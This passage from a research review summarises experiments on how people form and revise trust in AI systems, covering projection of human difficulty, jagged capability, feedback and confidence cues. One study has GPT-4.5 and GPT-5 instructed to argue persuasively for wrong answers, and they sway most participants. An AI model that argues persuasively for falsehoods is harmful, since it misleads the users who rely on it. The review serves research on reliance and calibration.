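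Vafa and colleagues also compared eight language models available at the time, up to GPT-4. The results are now dated, and they were weak evidence even then. For users willing to rely on a model when they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best. For users who required 99% confidence, it came last, but the scores ran only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker model. The scores also relied on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, each based on a single observed answer. It is still plausible that a stronger model does worse for users who need high confidence, because it gets more of the observed questions right, which raises people's expectations even for questions it will get wrong.

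Researchers are prone to the same inference, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in behavioural research. They may expect a model that defines "metaphor" well to recognise one, because a person usually can, but models frequently pass one such test and fail the other. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this happens because models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking. If so, expectations based on people will keep proving wrong in new cases even as developers fix individual faults. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how far off people's expectations are.

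### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a more specific account of these intuitions. They suggest that we judge other people using an "ability model", in which each person has some level of ability in a subject, each question has some difficulty, and the chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. In this model, failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard question is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one.

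Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils solve 16 out of 17 easy questions (94%) and half of the hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. After seeing one answer, the teacher should revise that estimate as follows.

| The pupil's answer | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Hard question, right | 71% |
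| Easy question, right | 54% |
| Hard question, wrong | 38% |
| Easy question, wrong | 23% |

*Projection* means applying this reasoning to an AI system while assuming that it finds the same questions hard as people do. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model,

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). Projection causes no trouble if the two kinds of difficulty coincide, and more the further they diverge.

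Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and did about equally well at every level of human difficulty. The 911 people who predicted its results expected it to do worse on harder problems. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their predictions fell roughly twice as steeply with difficulty.

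The researchers then tested how people updated their beliefs. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem, and estimated again. As the ability model predicts, a success raised the estimate more if the observed problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. Difficulty mattered less for failures. Based on their regression estimates, a 70-point difference in human difficulty changed the effect of a success by about 11 percentage points and the effect of a failure by about 5.

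#### Sixty decisions with feedback

One observed answer is very little evidence, so another experiment had each participant assign 60 mathematics problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level, to either a random human or the AI. After each assignment, the participant saw whether the choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, each participant chose humans or the AI for ten more problems of each level. The best choice was humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

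Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully will never settle on this division. When such a person sees the AI beat humans at high-school problems, they infer that it has more ability and must beat humans at grade-school problems too. They end up using the AI for everything or for nothing, and if they use it for nothing, they see no results that might correct their low opinion of it.

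The researchers presented the AI in two ways to vary the degree of projection. For 59 participants it was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58 it was a "black box", which the instructions described without any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both levels and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Since more than half of each group divided the work correctly, full projection describes only a minority of participants.

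Some of the over-adoption was probably due to chance. A participant who gave 15 of the grade-school problems to humans and 15 to the AI would see the AI do at least as well as the humans about 30% of the time, even though its true success rate was 12 percentage points lower. Using the AI for everything also reduced expected successes only from 14.4 to 13.2 out of 20. But chance affected both groups, so it does not explain why they differed. The black-box presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

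An earlier sample of 309 people also over-adopted less with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, and they labelled the two difficulty levels clearly for the second sample. The effect on over-adoption is therefore better supported than the claim that a neutral presentation leads to better decisions.

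#### Unreasonable answers to parents' questions

The third study used real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a set that people have checked. When it fails, it typically gives a sound answer to a different question. If a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake than the second.

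Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of failures like this, in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one much more reasonable. They then showed 905 parents or expectant parents three helpful answers and two failures. Half the participants saw reasonable failures and the rest saw unreasonable ones. Unreasonable failures reduced trust in Dewey by 75% more than reasonable ones did. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in link choices is the more reliable result.

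The study also shows that users can trust a system less when its errors are easy to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that the answer is wrong, but may take longer to dismiss an answer about installing car seats. The errors that most reduced trust in Dewey may therefore have been the easiest to catch.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Most users know little about how an AI system works, and human performance may be a reasonable place to start when judging what it can do. Learning how the system performs on each kind of task separately would avoid the false inferences, but it would take longer and might delay the use of a system that is already good enough.

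### When errors on easy tasks did not matter more

Researchers call an AI system's capabilities "jagged" when it fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at others that people find hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) adds that users cannot easily see where the weak spots are. Models have improved, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) still describe their performance as jagged. The latter, published in July, also finds that the leading systems have overtaken human experts on a broad range of well-defined tasks.

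If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, they should be put off by jagged performance, where a system fails at easy tasks but succeeds at harder ones. Anthis and colleagues predicted this, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results, and tested it on 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching charts of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success, under rules that made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

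More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The drop was small, given that a 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents at a 90% success rate and 25 cents at 50%. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

Whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference to bids. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was about 1 cent, with a standard error of the same size. The data are still compatible with a gap of 3 cents, which is about how much two additional errors lowered bids. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect gaps of around 5 cents.

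One possible reason this result differs from Dreyfuss and Raux's is that the studies measured different things. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the task, how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy diagrams made a significant difference to their answers. Opinions may change without affecting what people will pay. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the parents who saw unreasonable answers also changed their behaviour.

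Anthis and colleagues favour the explanation that participants in both groups could easily see where the tool failed, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. They suggest that people may accept a system with unusual weaknesses as long as they can predict them. If so, participants should have bid less on the kind of diagram that the tool got wrong and more on the others, and an average over all the new diagrams would hide this difference. They propose a further experiment in which the errors are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. The results with Marvin suggest that random errors would make learning harder, but nobody has yet shown that the visible pattern explains this null result.

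Familiarity with AI may also affect how people respond to errors. After five errors, only people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the errors had been on easy diagrams. Perhaps people who follow the subject already expect strange failures. But the analysis was exploratory, and the question was about reading and watching rather than use, so the result is weak evidence about experienced users.

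The ability model itself suggests another explanation. Everyone watched the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, so those who saw it fail on easy ones also saw it succeed on hard ones. In the example of the teacher and the pupil, a wrong answer to an easy question together with a right answer to a hard one leaves a 42% chance that the pupil is strong. A right answer to the easy question and a wrong answer to the hard one leave exactly the same chance. This is a general property of the Rasch model, one of the simplest that test designers use, in which

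chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

In this model, estimates of ability depend only on the total number of right answers, regardless of which questions they were. Participants who fully projected human difficulty onto the diagram tool could therefore have bid the same in both groups. In Dreyfuss and Raux's tests, successes could not offset failures in this way, because participants saw one result at a time or saw different failures with the same successes. The two sets of results may therefore not conflict. A test of this would show people errors on easy or hard tasks without the compensating successes.

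The questionnaire that did detect an effect was about AI in general, and people do seem to judge other AI systems by one system's errors. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. An employee who gives up on the expense chatbot may also avoid a better one that the company buys later. Vafa and colleagues studied generalisation between questions instead, and found that an answer to one question usually left beliefs about another unchanged. Both findings can be true, because people may see little connection between two topics and still think of all AI systems as much alike.

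Direct comparisons between patterns of errors are still rare. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper published in July, says the same about earlier research.

### Beyond short online tasks

Most of these participants were new to the system and worked for a few dollars in a single session. In Marvin's game, a wrong decision cost 16 cents. Vafa and colleagues' respondents earned $2.50 for answering 15 pairs of questions, typically in 12 minutes. Low stakes may make people careless, and they remove reasons for caution that an accountant or a nurse would have. The researchers also chose what participants saw, whereas people at work choose their own questions. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after two bad answers about travel never sees that it answers questions about meals well.

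Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with more skill and more reason to care. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, played 24 matches with AI teammates. The AI agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly, and players knew them only by nicknames. In one part of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it, but a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could "mute" an agent to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its agent answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence.

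Muting raised the average scores of eight of the nine teams. The researchers estimate that it achieved 79% of the gain available to a team that knew in advance how every agent would perform. Teams also muted agents more often on subjects where AI tends to be weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, so they had learned something about where agents make errors as well as how many they make. But 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the agent had already lost the team points. In the part of the game where teams discussed the agents' suggestions before answering, the share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. Question themes changed from game to game, so practice may not account for all of this improvement.

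These players learned more than Marvin's users had to, and did so under pressure. But there were only 23 of them, and they were trivia enthusiasts competing against a rival team. Like Marvin's users, they found out quickly and reliably whether the AI had been right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes overestimates of an AI system's capability from underestimates, and raises the question of whether either disappears with repeated use. The answer depends partly on what feedback users get, and the employee with the expense chatbot may get none for weeks.

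## Experiments on what people learn with and without being told the right answer

Marvin's users and the trivia players learned the correct answer soon after each decision. This *ground-truth feedback* let them count the AI's mistakes, including those they would not have noticed themselves. Most chatbot users get much less of it, and experiments show how much of people's learning depends on it.

### Why feedback is scarce

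Suppose the expense chatbot tells the employee that a taxi fare is claimable. The finance department takes three weeks to decide, and by then the employee has asked many other questions. If the department rejects the claim, the cause may be a lost receipt rather than the chatbot's advice. If it pays a claim that breaks policy, nobody learns of the mistake. And if the chatbot wrongly says the fare is not claimable, the employee never submits the claim, so the finance department never rules on it.

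Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe the same problem more generally. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, a job application can fail for many reasons, and some questions about history or personal relationships never get a settled answer. Users could check each answer immediately, but that takes time or means paying an expert. However, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) point out in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a programmer can run the code and a reader can look up a citation.

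### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on what people learn about an adviser with and without feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The researchers chose hard questions, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

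Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. During the first four conversations, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with every participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means that participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

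| Experiment (people kept) | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123) | AI | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128) | AI | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420) | AI | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | one-line hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | one-line hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (386) | AI | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
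| 4 | another person | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates in experiments 1 and 2 are high partly because the last question was the one the participant felt least sure about. Persuasion was much harder in experiment 3, where the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Experiment 3 also randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, whereas experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times and may have drawn different kinds of people.

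In experiment 3, when people received feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 67% of them and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The always-right adviser persuaded 38% and the always-wrong one 48%, but with only 97 people in the two groups together, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

#### What the feedback taught

The adviser was wrong in that last conversation, so the 67% is a rate of overreliance. Two-thirds of the people who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of people given no feedback. Jones and colleagues did not test this difference separately, but with roughly 50 people in each group it is about three standard errors. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but seems to have made them more likely to accept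 the first mistake of one that had always been right.

Participants had good reason to switch to the adviser's answer. Across the study, they were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence. In experiment 3, feedback showed them that two of their own four confident answers had been wrong, while the adviser had been right all four times. The feedback improved their user calibration (their sense of how often the adviser was right), but it gave them no way to tell which of the adviser's answers would be wrong.

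People could have made more use of an adviser's bad record. When a question has only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other option. Yet in experiment 1, after four confirmed errors in four conversations, 61% still adopted the adviser's answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure people were.

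#### Hints and human advisers

Some participants in experiment 3 saw a one-line message naming an answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Far fewer followed these hints than followed the conversations (17% against 42% overall), but a good record made people more likely to follow either. On the main measure, the effect of the record did not differ significantly between the two. The simplest explanation is that people learn how often a source is right, as they would with a weather forecast, and that a fluent argument is also persuasive in itself. The record did have a larger effect in conversations on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

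Experiment 4 replaced some of the AI advisers with other participants, who argued for assigned answers under the same instructions. The AI, now GPT-5, won agreement in 83% of all conversations and the human advisers in 65%. A perfect record raised the AI's success in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but made no significant difference for the human advisers. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of the questions. Even when assigned the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI, and their weak explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right. A person with relevant expertise, such as an accountant advising on expenses, might do much better.

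#### Trust that started high

People relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved itself. In the first conversation of experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. In experiment 1, reliance fell between the first and fourth conversations, from 77% to 54% for the adviser that was right half the time and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. In experiment 2, where people got no feedback, reliance did not change systematically.

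Trust may still grow when it is not already high. In experiment 4, trust rose from 83% to 90% after a perfect record, but the rise was not significant. The 83% came mostly from conversations in which the adviser was defending the truth, whereas in the last conversation the adviser did so only half the time. Correcting for this difference gives a rise from 74% to 90%. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and the evidence that trust grows is weaker than the evidence that confirmed errors reduce it.

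#### Doubting the answer but not the adviser

Participants without feedback could recognize some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But those who had resisted false answers followed the adviser in the last conversation about as often as everyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants may have needed someone to confirm the error before they drew that conclusion.

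People's ability to resist false answers also depended on what they already believed. Across all four experiments, true answers had an estimated advantage over false ones of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident beforehand, and about 1 point when they were 50% confident. The 1-point estimate is probably closer to ordinary use, because most people consult a chatbot when they are unsure.

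Even participants who knew the adviser was often wrong could not say why. In experiment 1, they rated "made errors" and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" as almost equally likely explanations, although only the second was true.

#### How far the results reach

Five short conversations in one sitting are a small sample of a person's experience with a chatbot. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody has tested the no-feedback condition with the older, more varied group in experiment 4.

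The advisers were also unlike ordinary chatbots. They argued for falsehoods on instruction, whereas an ordinary chatbot errs by accident and may express doubt or back down. A real product is also unlikely to be wrong every time. The adviser that was right half the time is more realistic, but the evidence on it is less consistent. With feedback, people switched to its answer significantly less often than to the always-right adviser's in experiment 4, but not in experiment 1.

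Hard questions with two options may make people look worse at judging advisers than they are. Earlier studies of numerical advice found that people could learn an adviser's quality without feedback. One reason is that some numerical guesses are plainly absurd, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution. People choosing between two plausible answers don't have that clue. Jones and colleagues also arranged for participants to be wrong about half of the questions they discussed, so participants couldn't judge the adviser by whether they agreed. By contrast, an employee who knows the meal policy well could first test the expense chatbot on that policy.

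### Where learning from feedback stops

People do not always learn from being told the right answer. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 US adults 30 rounds with a scripted AI system: ten on grammar, where the AI was right 30% of the time, ten on travel planning (60%) and ten on questions about pictures (90%). In each round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

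The researchers compared these estimates with a standard formula for learning from successes and failures:

expected accuracy = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's estimate before the task, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen so far, and S is the weight of the initial estimate, measured in imaginary earlier rounds. Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should drop to 64% after one failure or rise to 73% after one success. After ten grammar rounds with three right answers, the formula gives 50%, still well above the true 30%, so even an ideal learner with a firm initial opinion would need more than ten rounds to get close to the true figure.

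On average, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. (Estimates also carried over from one task to the next, a form of the generalisation described in the previous section.) *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 rounds and found that the estimate did not change at all in 67.3% of them. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as the formula prescribes. The average of about half therefore describes few individual responses. The 95% figure covers only rounds in which people visibly responded, so it does not prove that they reason almost perfectly once they pay attention.

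The "gate" is the question of whether feedback changes a stated belief at all. Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways in which learning can fail:

- The feedback arrives, but the person's estimate of the system stays where it was.
- The estimate moves in the right direction, but too little.
- The estimate moves, but the person goes on using the system as before.

Some people who left an estimate unchanged may have changed their minds slightly but not bothered to move the slider. In the example above, a success should move the estimate by less than three points, and later successes by even less. This probably does not explain every case. The participants who never changed an estimate in 30 rounds began each task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, and finished just as far away. Everyone else narrowed the gap from about 31 points to 21. The people who never moved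 the slider had seen equally surprising results, so they also had reason to change their estimates.

There is less evidence about the last kind of failure. In the original analysis, people with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy let it answer more often, so stated beliefs do have some effect on decisions. The reanalysis did not model how beliefs affect behaviour. The failure is clearer in experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues. After seeing the correct answers, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them took its advice in the last conversation.

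The three failures need different remedies. If single results don't change people's beliefs, a running total of the chatbot's past errors might work better than another correction. If people already know that the chatbot is weak on travel but still rely on it there, they may need help when deciding whether to use its answer. Biswas and colleagues propose remedies of both kinds but have not tested them.

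### Advice of unknown quality over 160 rounds

Five conversations may be too few for people to notice anything without feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) gave people far more practice. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. A \$6 bonus depended on the accuracy of a randomly chosen estimate. Participants were not told the true ages during the experiment.

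The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' own estimates fell on the right side of 50% in 62% of rounds before the advice and 66% after it, so most of them would have done better by adopting every recommendation. They left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of rounds. The 67.3% above concerned beliefs about the AI, whereas this figure concerns beliefs about a face. Leaving the estimate alone is also reasonable when the advice agrees with it, as it did in 62.5% of rounds. But even if nobody changed their estimate in those rounds, people must have ignored the AI in more than two-fifths of the rounds where it disagreed with them.

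When participants did respond, it was mostly to recommendations that strongly contradicted their own estimates. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised it by 29 percentage points on average after the opposite recommendation. Those with estimates closer to the middle changed them by about 8 points.

Half of the participants knew nothing about the AI's quality. The other half read that it was right about 76% of the time, better than most humans, and saw its accuracy for each age group in every round. This information made almost no difference, as both groups left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged and ended up equally accurate. Afterwards, the informed group estimated that the AI had been right 68% of the time on average, and the uninformed group 67%. Kovach and colleagues suggest that an overall accuracy rate adds little when people already have a roughly correct idea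 of it, and that users may need to know where the system is reliable. Neither group showed a clear improvement in accuracy over the 160 rounds. The experiment had no condition in which participants learned the true ages, so it cannot show how much that feedback would have helped.

Another analysis covered 3,122 rounds in which the AI must have seemed obviously wrong: the participant was at least 90% sure, the AI contradicted them, and they moved their estimate by 5 points or less. In the next round, participants changed their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other rounds. But most of these rounds came from people who rarely listened to the AI anyway. After adjustment for the individual, the round, the recommendation and the participant's initial estimate, the difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which chance could explain. Like Jones and colleagues' participants,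 these people seem to have dismissed advice they disbelieved without losing trust in the AI. Some of the advice they dismissed was correct, but they had no way of finding out.

### Recovery after confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how trust recovers when feedback is plentiful. Participants played a 60-round betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each round, they saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

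Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide, running from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. One group saw ten normal rounds, then five in which the system was wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal rounds. Their bets averaged 5 cents, against 7 cents in a control group that saw only normal rounds. Five right answers given with low confidence did less damage. (The next section covers displayed confidence as a substitute for feedback.)

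Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Right judgements, up to round 40 | Right judgements, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
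| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's judgement improved again but their bets hardly did. By the final rounds, the group with five errors could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, yet still bet 1.5 cents less. A single error had no significant effect on bets.

The researchers treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the system, but participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. A small bet therefore shows that someone felt unsure of their own judgement of the system, which is not quite the same as distrusting it. Small bets also cost participants money on average, because a winning bet gained as much as a losing one lost. To maximise their average earnings, they should have bet the full 10 cents every time on whichever side seemed likelier. After the errors, the group that had seen five errors earned 158 cents,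 compared with 207 for the control group.

The game took about seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might soften the effect of an error. Real use could also make recovery slower, because people who give up on a real system stop seeing its results, while participants in the game saw every result even when they bet nothing.

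## Experiments on confidence scores, hedged wording, explanations and sources

An employee who gets no feedback can still judge an answer by the chatbot's reply, which may include a confidence percentage, a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", a reason, or a link to the policy. Designers add these cues hoping users will accept right answers and question wrong ones. In experiments, people respond strongly to most of these cues, but often in much the same way whether the answer is right or wrong.

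### What readers infer from an explanation

A language model computes a probability for each possible answer, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well the text conveys the model's confidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and gave GPT-4o trivia questions. All three are now old models. For multiple choice, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people read the questions with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

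The researchers used two measures to compare these estimates with the model's own confidence. They calculated the *calibration error* by grouping judgements with similar confidence, finding the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups given more weight. The *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which measures discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

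| Whose confidence | Calibration error: GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o | AUC: GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers shown ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's own probabilities did much better, although their reliability varies, as a later section explains. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers wanted questions at every level of model confidence, and the resulting set was harder than the full benchmark, with GPT-3.5 getting 55% right instead of 63%. A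 reader who knew the model's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated it on this set. The choice of questions does not as easily explain why readers were so much worse than the model's probabilities at identifying correct answers.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain, but also when the explanation was longer. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the three models, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of certainty with no reasons, so the extra text made answers more convincing without helping readers judge them.

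The last row of the table also comes from this experiment, although no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. Participants saw all three wordings at every level of model confidence, and the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" at 65% or below and "sure" above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to give good results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But when the results are averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5 still had an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations.

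Matching the wording did not lead people to give more correct answers themselves. They picked the model's answer in 82% of their responses to the multiple-choice questions. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can find a better one, for instance by looking it up or asking an expert.

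Rewording can also introduce errors. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a physics question correctly, but when told to explain briefly why it was unsure, it named a different option as correct. Another experiment reduced this risk by having the models rewrite their original explanations in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

Steyvers and colleagues suggested two reasons why ordinary explanations sound so sure, but tested neither. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that a model that has already written an answer may then write whatever text best fits that answer.

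### Confidence labels

People respond to stated confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after the neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the difference between the extremes is far too large to be chance.

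Whether such responses help depends on the quality of the confidence label. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was "calibrated" on eight puzzles, meaning right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. It was "miscalibrated" on seven, where right advice came with low confidence or wrong advice with high confidence. The other five had medium confidence.

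Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points after miscalibrated advice (0 to 4). With miscalibrated labels, people were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice and to keep a wrong answer despite right advice. An index of the first mistake was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. A similar index of the second was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones, where a value above 1 means that people kept the wrong answer more often than they switched.

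In this experiment, "calibrated" labels matched the correctness of each individual answer. That is perfect discrimination, which no real system can achieve because it would have to identify all its wrong answers. The miscalibrated labels were equally extreme in the opposite direction. The 18-point difference therefore shows how far people follow a label, and a realistic improvement in a confidence score would have a smaller effect. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

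Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Any such awareness did little to protect them, since they kept following the misleading labels. Those labels were almost useless as a guide, correctly indicating whether the advice was right or wrong on only eight of the 15 puzzles marked high or low confidence.

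### Hedges that carry no information

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged wording on 404 people in the US, who answered eight yes/no medical questions and could consult any source. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

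Participants who used the AI without hedges got 64% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 73%, while impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not a significant improvement. The group without AI did best, at 74%. They found most of their answers through ordinary internet searches, which participants with the AI seldom made.

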